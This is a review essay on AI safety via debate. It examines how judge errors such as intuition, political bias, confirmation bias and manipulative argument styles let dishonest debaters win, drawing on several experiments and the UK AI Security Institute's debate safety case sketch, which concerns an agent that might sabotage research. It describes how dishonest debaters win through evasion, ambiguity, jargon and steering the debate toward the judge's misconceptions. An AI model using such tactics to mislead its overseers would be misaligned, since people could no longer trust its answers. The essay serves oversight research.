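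Later studies are harder to dismiss. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists, in a footnote, four studies from 2020 to 2022 that did not find the effects in question. One of them is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), for which the researchers registered their plan in advance. The footnote also lists a 2023 study that took account of complaints about the earlier replications and did not find the effects either. It would be unwise to reject numerate judges because of the original experiment. But the simpler finding, that people read the same figures differently when the topic is political, still gives a debater something to exploit.

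When the debaters' final disputed subclaim is only about how to read some figures, Bob, the honest debater, has a possible reply. He can show the judge the table with neutral labels, ask which row did better, and restore the real labels once the judge has answered. That wouldn't help if Alice disputed how the figures were collected, since the judge's politics could still determine which source they trust.

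### Questions that nobody can mark

Rahman and colleagues could count their judges' mistakes because experts had already established which claims were true. Many philosophical questions have no such established answers. When Buhl and colleagues posted their safety case sketch online, Wei Dai, who has written for many years about decision theory and AI alignment, challenged its assumption that human judges supply good enough input. Debaters might ask a judge a type of question the judge has never considered, and the judge might then answer in confusion or need a long time to think.

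Wei Dai argues that people generally handle unfamiliar questions by doing philosophy, which is slow, and that they accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. He cites the split between analytic and continental philosophy as an example, and adds that analytic philosophers disagree confidently among themselves. He hopes that people can make progress if left to themselves, but doubts that the process would survive much pressure from systems optimising against it.

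Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of both the sketch and the original debate paper, broadly agreed with the concern. One remedy he suggested was to formalise parts of a subject as code or proofs, check the formal version against human judgments on familiar questions, and then send fewer questions to human judges. Wei Dai replied that formal solutions in philosophy have a poor record. His examples were decision theory, the study of rational choice, and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that gives more weight to simpler explanations. He said that proposals in both areas looked good at first but turned out to have flaws when people examined them more deeply.

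Irving thinks that both have lasted in the sense that matters, much as Newtonian physics has, which is wrong but works across a large domain. Suppose people have only theory A, while the AI systems have worked out a better theory B that people cannot check. Debate might still establish that a question lies outside the range in which anyone has tested theory A, and people would then know not to rely on A. The drawback is that they can't use what the systems know about B. Irving accepts that this loss would be too great if succeeding in the world required theory B, for instance in a contest between several AI systems.

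The comparison with physics is imperfect. Physicists found the limits of Newton's theory by comparing its predictions with measurements, but the usual evidence against a decision theory is an imagined case in which its advice seems wrong. That impression is itself a human judgment of the kind Wei Dai distrusts. He also points out that nobody can formally describe the domain in which these theories are right. In a debate, the claim that a question lies within the tested range could become a leaf, so a dishonest debater could try to win by misstating where that range ends.

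Wei Dai raised a related problem in the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The protocol in that post depends on the judge error fraction, ε, the share of questions, under a stated distribution, that the judge gets wrong. Dai asked how an experiment could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that, for some questions, larger and more expert teams with more time could produce more accurate answers, which would help researchers estimate ε. Otherwise, he suggested, they could raise the allowance for error until the protocol stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little.

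More effort helps with questions such as whether a proof has a gap, because experts who study the proof for longer tend to converge. But two expert teams might end up further apart if they spend longer on a question such as how much weight to give people who do not yet exist. If they did agree, it might be because they share a starting assumption. Irving's other approach, which he concedes "isn't amazing", is to find the largest judge error rate that the protocol can tolerate, but the judge's real error rate could be higher.

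Another commenter replied that Wei Dai had conflated two kinds of question. The first kind has a true answer that takes a lot of work to find. The commenter expects these questions to cause trouble in technical subjects sooner than in philosophy, so the remedy should work for any subject. The second kind, which includes much of ethics and decision theory, has no true answer, and people can only weigh their intuitions and decide. The commenter thinks that deciding badly could waste most of the value of the future, but that this problem is separate from getting debate to work.

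Checking whether a large program contains a hidden flaw can be as hard as checking anything in philosophy, and a method that handles one might handle the other. It is less clear that value questions are a separate problem. When a value claim appears at a leaf of the debate, the judge still has to rule on it, and training rewards whichever debater the ruling favours. Excluding value claims would require someone to recognise them, and people also disagree about which claims count, since many philosophers believe that ethical questions have true answers.

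Wei Dai's objection is also stronger for some debates than for others. It applies fully to a debate about what an AI system ought to value, but hardly at all to one about which of two programs runs faster, as long as the debaters keep to that question.

### Turning a measurement into an acceptable risk

A debater who is losing on the facts has a reason to stray from the question. Buhl and colleagues restrict their sketch to research questions that don't involve value judgments, but a value judgment can enter through a subclaim. One of their sample questions is which decision rule is "appropriate" for caching context (storing material so that an AI system doesn't have to process it again). Stored material can go out of date, so a rule that saves more computing time may also cause more mistakes.

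Suppose researchers ask whether a new caching rule is as reliable as the old one. Tests show that the new rule supplies out-of-date material in 1 task in 2,000 and the old rule in 1 in 50,000, so the correct answer is no. Alice accepts both measurements but argues for yes with two subclaims. The first is that both error rates are acceptable for this work, and the second is that two rules with acceptable error rates are equally reliable. If Bob attacks the first subclaim, the outcome depends on how much risk the judge will tolerate. He should attack the second, because the researchers asked about reliability and the new rule fails 25 times as often.

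If the researchers ask instead whether the new rule is appropriate, judges can't answer from the measurements alone, because they also need a view on how many failures are too many. Alice can say that 99.95% of tasks will use current material, and Bob can say that a company running a million tasks a day will have 500 faulty ones every day. Both descriptions are accurate, so if judges tend to approve the rule after hearing hers and reject it after hearing his, they are inconsistent, and training will reward debaters for learning which description persuades which judge.

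A dishonest opponent can use the same move against a true claim. If an honest Alice says that a detector catches 98% of sabotaged training runs and is therefore good enough to use, Bob can accept the 98% and challenge "good enough". If the judge is unusually cautious, Alice loses even though she made no factual mistake. She would have been safer claiming only the 98%, but the researchers may have needed to know whether to use the detector.

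The obvious precaution is to set the limit before the debate. If the question is whether the new rule fails in fewer than 1 task in 10,000, the judge needs only the test results. Someone still has to choose that limit, but the debaters don't, so they can't tailor it to a judge. The limit must also cover everything that matters. If it counts failures without regard to their seriousness, a debater can argue that the failures are trivial or that one of them would be disastrous, and the judge is again deciding a question of values.

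Setting limits in advance will be difficult in the work for which Buhl and colleagues want to use debate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which three of the sketch's authors wrote with a colleague, argues that alignment research contains many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether a collection of findings shows that a new AI system is safe enough to deploy. Even if every finding is correct, researchers can combine them into an overconfident assessment, and there may be no agreed rule for how much doubt is too much.

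## Subclaims that contradict the judge's intuition

Some claims look wrong at first sight even though they have nothing to do with politics or values. For example, when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts in a glass of water, the water level stays the same. A judge may expect the level to fall, because the bubble took up room that the meltwater won't, so a debater who defends the truth may start at a disadvantage.

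On a question with two possible answers, people who know nothing are right about half the time, and people who share a wrong intuition are right less often. An average near 50% is harder to interpret because it can come from guessing or from two groups with opposite beliefs, such as political camps whose errors cancel out in a mixed panel.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran the debates described in *Writeup* (2020) at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They took the ice cube question from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. People played both debaters, standing in for AI systems that know more than the judge. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

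They looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong but the debaters could answer reliably. They also avoided questions with a simple, decisive argument for the right answer, so an honest debater could not expect to win as quickly as Bob did by showing that 91 is 7 times 13.

In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of paid online workers. The team worried that the workers were rushing, but the results were still unreliable after it switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

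Dishonest debaters often won by evasion. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and changed the subject by asking a new one. Other dishonest debaters took control of how the judge approached the problem by dividing it up in the wrong way, then making claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer.

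The team responded with a stricter format. In each round, the debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last round. To be cautious, the team made crux steering as easy as the format allowed by letting the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue.

Narrowing the debate exposed another weakness, which was that a dishonest debater could make a vague claim early on and later give it whatever meaning was most convenient. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, which made it hard to describe an unfamiliar concept precisely. Barnes and colleagues countered this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since been attacked,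 so a dishonest debater must settle on one meaning in advance or risk inconsistent answers. With human players, the team approximated this by using two people on each side.

Wins by evasion or ambiguity are poor evidence about intuition, because the judge never had a clear claim to assess. Even a judge with excellent physical intuition could lose track of such a debate. Cross-examination pins down what a claim means, but a clear and true claim can still look false. Misleading ways of dividing up a problem are more relevant here, since they work only if the wrong approach seems natural to the judge. Barnes and colleagues gave up statistical comparisons so they could revise the rules faster. They describe how dishonest debaters won but do not count how many wins came from each cause.

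### Debates about fusion and supersonic aircraft

In an October 2026 experiment, Carro, Mester and colleagues recorded what people believed before and after a debate (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology. Each pair had one true statement and one false one, so guessing would be right half the time. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, produced a record 59 megajoules of energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained any fusion reaction. No outside experts checked the statements.

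Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that someone has or has not achieved controlled fusion on Earth. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, debated for three rounds, each arguing an assigned side. The researchers kept 507 responses across five experiments with people recruited online.

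In the main debate experiment, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.61%) were right afterwards. A change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = .028). Nineteen people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Their accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

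The starting figure of 41.3% could reflect a shared wrong intuition or just guessing. If 92 people answered by tossing coins, the number of right answers would differ from the expected 46 by at least eight about 12% of the time. Two other groups, who read the same kind of debate before a discussion, started at 52.0% and 50.5%.

The averages do hide a pattern, though. Adding the three groups together gives 324 people, whose answers differed sharply according to their general belief about the topic:

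| General belief | People | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 181 | 65% | 70% |
| False | 143 | 28% | 44% |
| All | 324 | 48% | 59% |

People with a false general belief were wrong 72% of the time, more often than if they had guessed, because Carro and colleagues had written each false statement to fit that belief. The other group leaned towards the truth, which brought the average across both groups to about 50%. The researchers kept the two groups roughly equal in size, at times by dropping responses at random, so the average is poor evidence of how common these false beliefs are.

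In the combined figures, the overall gain was about 10 points, less than the 16 in the main experiment. People with a false belief gained the most from debate, but they were still wrong 56% of the time afterwards. If that rate held in training, a dishonest debater that steered towards such judges would win slightly more often than it lost. But with only 143 people, the true rate could be a little below half.

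These beliefs were also weak. Carro and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about, and the average confidence before the main debate was 58 out of 100. Someone who has never read about fusion has little reason to resist a good argument, but an intuition about ice and water comes from years of seeing both and may be harder to change.

To test whether debate corrects the underlying belief or only settles a single claim, another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. If a judge still holds the mistaken belief, a dishonest debater can use it again on a related claim. Accuracy was 50.56% before the debate and 58.43% after it, but the latter was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because final accuracy was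 within a percentage point of the main experiment's. But the margin of error on that comparison, from about 13 points worse than the main experiment to 15 points better, is too wide to tell.

### Groups of judges and weaker models

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and combined their votes after the fact. The majority was right in 43.06% of groups before the debate and 62.50% after it. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.83% before the debate to 65.28% after it. Both gains were significant (p = .028).

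These averages again combine two very different kinds of group, with 36 groups of each:

| Belief held by most of the group | Majority right before | Majority right after | Confidence-weighted vote right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 67% | 83% | 86% |
| False | 19% | 42% | 44% |

Voting after a debate worked very well when most members held the true belief, but when most held the false belief, the group was still wrong more often than right. The overall figure of 62.50% therefore depends on an even mix of the two cases, and a debater who can choose the topic has no reason to preserve that mix.

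Discussion did little to improve judges' accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 62.99% to 62.20%. Another 105 people each held a discussion with two language models arguing opposite sides. Their accuracy went from 54.29% to 57.14%, which was not a significant change.

The panels of seven consisted only of language models. Carro and colleagues instructed some of the models to hold the true general belief and others the false one, giving one belief or the other a majority of one. Voting panels of Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker Anthropic model, had an accuracy of 53.79% with three judges and 56.31% with seven, and the difference was not significant. Requiring three judges to agree cut accuracy from 48.96% to 44.04%.

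The discussions suggest why. When one judge in a panel of three disagreed with the other two, it switched to their answer 25.8% of the time if it was right and 17.7% of the time if it was wrong. In panels that mixed different models, the lone judge switched more often when it was wrong, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges from 58.26% to 64.29%. The judges in the mixed panels also played people of different backgrounds, so either kind of variety could have helped.

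Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of single model judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% before the debate to 90.40% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though this could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When instructed to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.13% to 8.08%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.54% to 20.2%.

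The models were instructed to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may have given more weight to the first instruction, so these instructed beliefs should not be treated as intuitions. Still, debates that raised people's average accuracy made several models less accurate, which is a reason not to assume that a model can replace a human judge.

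### Judges who have already seen an answer

A judge's initial view may also come from an AI system. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a system's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In an experiment that Bowman and colleagues published in 2022, people who could question a language model answered more accurately than either people alone or the model alone. This suggested that careful questioning exposes a model's errors. But a reanalysis found that, on the factual questions, people who ended up right had sent the model fewer messages than those who ended up wrong, an average of 4.52 against 5.60. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.61 and 5.80.

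Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. The association between longer conversations and wrong answers can't prove that participants did this, because hard questions could cause both. The association also did not appear on the reading-comprehension questions.

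In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. When asked directly, the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

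Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but always copying the model's answer would have scored 75%. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but it did make people more cautious. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for people who did not read both. They were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. This is encouraging for debate, but it comes from an exploratory analysis.

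In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer after the model had initially been wrong. In 20 of these, the model itself switched to the right answer. In 40 others, the participant caught the model in a contradiction, worked out the right answer from several replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues note that catching contradictions would not work against a system that lies consistently.

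In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on similar subjects, with more time and better tools. For each question, they first estimated the chance that each answer was right. They then read an answer by GPT-4, a stronger model that was again right 75% of the time, and made a second estimate. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, they made a final estimate. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

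The suggestions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't, and experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful. A separate group of ten people who worked without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. After their research, participants in both halves of the main experiment were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even among the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

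Some of that confidence was reasonable. A person who knows nothing about surgery should give an answer about a 75% chance of being correct if its source is right three times in four. Research should then have lowered that estimate when the answer was wrong, but it raised the estimate instead. Recchia and colleagues think that people may have gained confidence whenever they confirmed any detail in the answer, even one that didn't settle the question. Or people may never have found the evidence against the answer, since the subjects were hard and time was short. These explanations can't be distinguished from the final estimates alone.

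More time does not reliably correct a judge who has already formed a view. A dishonest debater could exploit this by filling an argument with true details for the judge to confirm. An honest debater is supposed to point out which detail matters, but the participants in the second experiment had no opponent to do this. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

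Debate can also avoid giving the judge an initial view, because when two copies of the same system argue assigned sides, the judge need not know which answer the system would have given. But Recchia and colleagues warn that judges may guess that answer. For example, a judge deciding whether a generally reliable AI system is telling the truth about its own goals may start out inclined to believe the system.

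### Breaking the claim into obvious steps

Whether debate can overcome a wrong intuition depends on what the honest debater can offer in place of the claim that looks wrong. For the ice cube, the honest debater can give a short argument. A floating 20-gram cube pushes aside 20 grams of water. It melts into 20 grams of water, which exactly fills the space the cube took up below the surface. The bubble makes the cube larger but adds almost no weight, so the cube just floats higher.

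Suppose Alice says that the water level falls when a floating hollow ice cube melts, because the hollow cube takes up more space than a solid one of the same weight. Bob can agree that it takes up more space and point out that all the extra volume is above the water. The judge can then check Bob's steps one at a time instead of weighing one impression of melting ice against another.

This works only if the judge accepts every step, and a step that is obvious to a physicist may not be obvious to the judge. For example, the judge may doubt that a floating cube pushes aside exactly its own weight in water. Bob can answer that if the cube were gone, the surrounding water would hold up the water that filled the space its submerged part had filled, so the cube and that water must weigh the same. If the judge doubts that too, Bob has to justify that claim as well.

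In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that such arguments soon become long. Their honest argument about a problem with three icebergs had more than 20 claims by the time just one branch reached a claim simple enough to judge. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of the other claims. To avoid this, the debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on an iceberg, including the slight lift from the air.

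In two other honest arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a true step for the honest debater to win. A dishonest debater can say that the step is 96% likely to be true instead of calling it false, and a judge who finds the step merely plausible may agree.

People sometimes know that a claim is true but can't break it down into subclaims. Barnes and colleagues dropped a question about the odd behaviour of a slinky, a loose coil spring, because videos showed what it does but their debaters couldn't explain why. A judge who can trust the video can accept the claim without an explanation.

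The hardest cases are those where an expert's confidence comes from long experience rather than from evidence they can show the judge. An engineer may rightly distrust a design that looks sound to everyone else, yet be unable to explain the flaw in terms a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could support, in a reasonable time, with an argument a layperson could verify step by step. When a debate depends on one of those answers and it looks wrong to the judge, the honest debater has no simpler argument to offer, while the dishonest debater only has to agree with the judge's first impression.

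## An experiment with detective stories and 369 judges

A judge's first impression depends on how a debater presents a claim as well as on what the claim is about. Technical language or length might win support for almost any claim, true or false. Errors caused by presentation affect training differently from errors tied to the type of claim, because either debater can use jargon, whereas base-rate neglect favours whoever defends the 95% figure.

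For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026, Gefei Liu and four colleagues at Brown University tested four styles of argument on human judges. They used detective stories, so they knew the right answer to every debate.

### Building the 68 debates

The stories come from a puzzle website. Del and Fishel (2022), in *True Detective*, had already collected 191 of the site's mysteries to test language models. The site's readers solve 47% on average, compared with about 24% expected from guessing.

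Liu and colleagues picked four stories, about a missing quarterback, a stolen necklace, a missing briefcase and a stolen school trophy. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent character whom the site's readers most suspected. Each model described the facts, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the facts as they liked but could not invent any. Judges never saw the original story, only what the debaters told them.

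The team applied four manipulations to each side in two versions, so each story had 16 manipulated debates and one plain one. An anchoring debater picked one early point and kept returning to it as the standard for judging everything else. A debater using fallacies relied on faulty reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations were possible. A debater using jargon restated ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms. A verbose debater gave a second reason with extra facts to support it.

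Verbosity in this sense changes more than presentation, because it adds a second relevant reason. That reason is evidence, so a judge who gives it some weight may be reasoning well. The opponent's turns were the same as in the plain debate, so they contained no reply to the extra reason.

The team recruited 400 people online, from 35 countries, and each judged one debate. Judges who identified the side that accused the real culprit earned a $0.50 bonus. The team excluded people who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast, which left 369. Of these, 72 had read a plain debate and 297 had read a manipulated one.

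### The manipulated side won more often

The side using a manipulation won 174 of the 297 verdicts, or 58.6%. Each side of each story used each manipulation about equally often, so that figure would have been near 50% if the manipulations had no effect. Liu and colleagues estimate the average shift at 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = .002). A debater was therefore about 17 percentage points more likely to win when using a manipulation than when facing one, which is twice the reported shift.

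| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker manipulates | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker manipulates | 149 | 49.7% |

On this account, the first speaker should have done better when manipulating than in a plain debate, but they did slightly worse. Chance could explain this, since the plain group had only 72 judges, but the result means that the evidence for an effect comes from comparing manipulated debates with each other.

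The four manipulations had estimated effects of 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, since each estimate rests on only 72 to 76 judges, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Verbosity, which had the largest estimate, was also the manipulation that added evidence. The interval around the pooled figure accounts for variation between judges but not between stories, of which there were only four.

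Judges were right about 51% of the time in both plain and manipulated debates. Based on the published counts, they were right about 60% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit used manipulative techniques, and about 43% when the other side did. So the techniques seem to have helped true and false accusations by similar amounts.

If training teaches both debaters to use jargon, its effects might cancel out, and the verdicts would depend on the evidence again. If only the dishonest debater uses it, perhaps because training for honesty discourages empty language, it would systematically bias judges in favour of falsehood. Liu and colleagues did not test a debate in which both sides manipulated, so their results can't show whether the effects would cancel.

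The judges also did no better than tossing a coin, even in the plain debates, where their accuracy was 51%. The experiment had no group that judged the cases without a debate, so this result doesn't show that debate was useless. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, could compare debate with a single adviser.

### Speaking order or harder stories

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second (p < .001). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but differences between the stories could also explain it, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always second in the other two.

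Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy did differ by story. It was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. These differences could come from the order, the stories themselves or how well the models argued each case.

Votes on the puzzle website give some reason to take the order effect seriously. The real culprit received 84% of readers' guilty votes against the two debated suspects in the quarterback story, 53% in the necklace story, 58% in the briefcase story and 86% in the trophy story. People who read the full text therefore did not find the second pair harder. A better test would run every story in both orders. If speaking first helps, a debate protocol can limit the effect by reversing the order for half of the judges.

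### Noticing the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed biased argument and which side seemed more biased. In the manipulated debates, 30% of judges correctly named the manipulated side. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = .014).

Spotting a manipulation may help a judge resist it. But judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so those who had rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Judges were also poor at telling whether a debate was manipulated, with 55% reporting bias in the manipulated debates and 49% in the plain ones.

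Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were about as accurate about the crime as those who didn't (52% against 51%). This makes sense because the manipulated side accused the real culprit about half the time. A judge who always voted against jargon would also vote against honest debaters who used it. Judges' self-rated familiarity with the technique used in the debate didn't help either.

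### Physical evidence and other reasons

The experiment's closest evidence on claim types comes from the judges' written explanations, 242 of which two researchers sorted by the main reason given. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others were right 46% of the time. If that gap reflected how well people judge different kinds of claim, a dishonest debater would gain by moving the dispute away from physical evidence.

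The gap looks different when split by story:

| Story | Right, citing physical evidence | Right, citing something else |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Necklace | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Briefcase and trophy | 2 of 3 | 51 of 129 (40%) |
| All | 43 of 56 (77%) | 86 of 186 (46%) |

Judges who cited physical evidence gave better verdicts in the necklace story and slightly worse ones in the quarterback story. Hardly anyone cited it in the two stories that judges found hardest, so those stories lower the average for every other kind of reason.

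Even the necklace result is hard to interpret. The physical clue against the thief, Fiona, is that her pointed heels leave dents in carpet. The innocent colonel wears a suit with large pockets, where he could have hidden the necklace. Judges who mentioned the pockets often did so to argue that he had an opportunity. The researchers classified 13 explanations in this story as opportunity, and only two of those 13 judges were right. But the pockets are physical evidence too, so the categories partly reflect which suspect a judge had chosen. The judges also wrote their explanations after deciding, so those who chose Fiona would naturally mention her shoes.

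These figures don't support the idea that judges are especially prone to error about motive. Of the 11 judges who cited motive, character or sympathy, 9 were right, though 10 of the 11 were judging the quarterback story, which was the easiest. The least accurate judges relied on opportunity (41% right) or suspicious behaviour (29% right).

Detective fiction may also give physical clues an importance they lack elsewhere. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how well language models find the best explanation for evidence, tells them that in these puzzles "the obvious reading is usually wrong". A mystery writer can make a heel mark decisive and a shifty manner meaningless, but that choice doesn't show which claims people judge well in a dispute about software.

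To test whether moving a debate from physical evidence to motive lowers accuracy, an experimenter would have to change the subject of the dispute while keeping the crime and the culprit the same. For example, each of 40 new stories could contain a physical clue and a motive that point to the culprit, plus a misleading clue of each kind that points to someone else. One version of the debate would end on the physical clues and the other on the motives. Each judge would read one version, chosen at random, and the order of the speakers would also be random. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 65% to 50% would take about 170 judges per version, or more if the stories varied much in difficulty.

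A fall might mean that the motives were weaker evidence, in which case even a perfect judge would do worse. To rule this out, the experimenter could have a separate group read the full stories without time pressure and rate how strongly each clue pointed to the culprit, then use the ratings to match the clues for strength. A further experiment would reward dishonest debaters for winning, let them choose the subject and count how often they chose motive.

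### Does the evidence support the title?

The experiment supports the conclusion that certain styles of argument can shift people's verdicts when the opponent doesn't respond to them. This is narrower than the title's claim that cognitive biases compromise debate.

Before recruiting any judges, Liu and colleagues showed every manipulated debate to six language models and compared their verdicts with those on the plain version. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it, and they regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and unfiltered manipulations would probably have had a smaller effect. But training would select debaters' arguments far more strongly, over many debates, so the figure is not an upper limit on what a trained debater could achieve.

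The fixed opponent is a more serious limitation. The opponent's text was the same whether the other side reasoned well or committed a fallacy, so the opponent never pointed out, for instance, that "limited probative value" adds no new fact. The judges couldn't step in either, for example to ask where the colonel's coat was when the necklace disappeared. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by contrast, judges took turns speaking with the debaters, saw verified quotations from the source text and decided when to stop.

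The experiment also doesn't settle whether training would produce these strategies, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Some evidence from outside debate suggests it might. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training a language model against its own judgments, without reference answers, can make its answers more convincing without making them more correct. That setup has no opponent rewarded for exposing mistakes, so it doesn't show whether debate would prevent the problem.

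### Checklists for judges

Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before giving a verdict, but they did not test this. They cite two precedents, scoring rubrics in competitive debate and the checklists that Guthrie and colleagues proposed for courts. They say such measures have made decisions more consistent across judges.

Consistency doesn't help if the judges share an error, as many would about the flagged training run. A checklist would need an item aimed at that error, such as a question about how common sabotage is among training runs in general.

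Guthrie and colleagues support checklists partly with evidence from medicine, where a computerised reminder system reduced unsafe diagnostic workups from 45.2% to 32.7%. They also warn that judges given a list of factors sometimes base their decisions on only a few of them. Neither courts nor hospitals test how well a checklist works when a debater has trained to satisfy each item.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) randomly assigned 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States to receive different kinds of AI advice, or none, on scenarios designed to trigger four biases, including anchoring. AI advice could reduce bias, but how much depended on the bias and the form of the advice.

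The AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) works from written rules for assessing mathematical arguments. One rule is to ignore persuasive language, but it doesn't explain how to tell persuasive language from a good argument. Another is to mark a solution wrong if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. Because this rule concerns a type of claim rather than presentation, the judge has something definite to look for. However, an honest debater then loses by citing a true theorem that would take too long to prove.

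Liu and colleagues also raise the possibility of directing judges' attention to physical evidence, but note that their data don't show this would improve accuracy. In the manipulated debates, judges who relied on physical evidence still chose the manipulated side 69% of the time. In the necklace story, a debater accusing the colonel could satisfy a checklist item on physical evidence by pointing to the colonel's pockets.

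## The UK AI Security Institute's debate safety case sketch

A company that wanted to rely on debate would have to show that the errors its judges still make, even with a good checklist, can't lead to disaster. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, outlined one for debate. They call it a sketch because several of its claims still lack evidence, and they don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques.

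### A research agent in an offline datacentre

The sketch covers an AI agent that does AI research for the company that built it. The agent works in an offline datacentre and sends out finished papers. A second AI system, the oracle, answers questions, but Buhl and colleagues leave it to a separate, similar argument. They worry that the agent might sabotage research, for example by faking data or designing a misleading experiment.

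The company trains the agent through debate and keeps doing so while the agent works. Debaters argue about whether an answer is true, or whether an action is the right next step, and the company regularly retrains the models on the results. To check each finished paper more thoroughly, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and the company uses the paper only if it is judged true in every debate.

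The safety case has four key claims. The first is that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing its approach. The second is that an agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers. The third is that the agent's error rate will not rise much during deployment. The fourth is that an agent that is mostly correct can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

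Judging errors most directly threaten the claim that playing the debate game well leads to correct answers. They also weaken the protection that retraining offers. If judges reward a kind of false answer in training, retraining the agent on their verdicts rewards it again, so the error rate may stay stable because the agent keeps making the same mistake. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so an agent that has learned a judge's misconception is not honest by their definition, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

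### An ideal computation with a judge at every leaf

Nobody can directly check whether the agent's answers are correct, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary computation, M, that would take far too much computing power to run. M generates every possible argument and counterargument at every stage, and a simulated human judge rules at the end of every path. A real debate follows one path and is supposed to reach the answer M would reach.

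The argument then needs two conditions to hold. Debate must give the same answers as M, or as a slightly altered version of M, since training is never exact. M and its slightly altered versions must also give true answers for most tasks. Obfuscated arguments could make the first condition fail, and judging errors could make the second fail.

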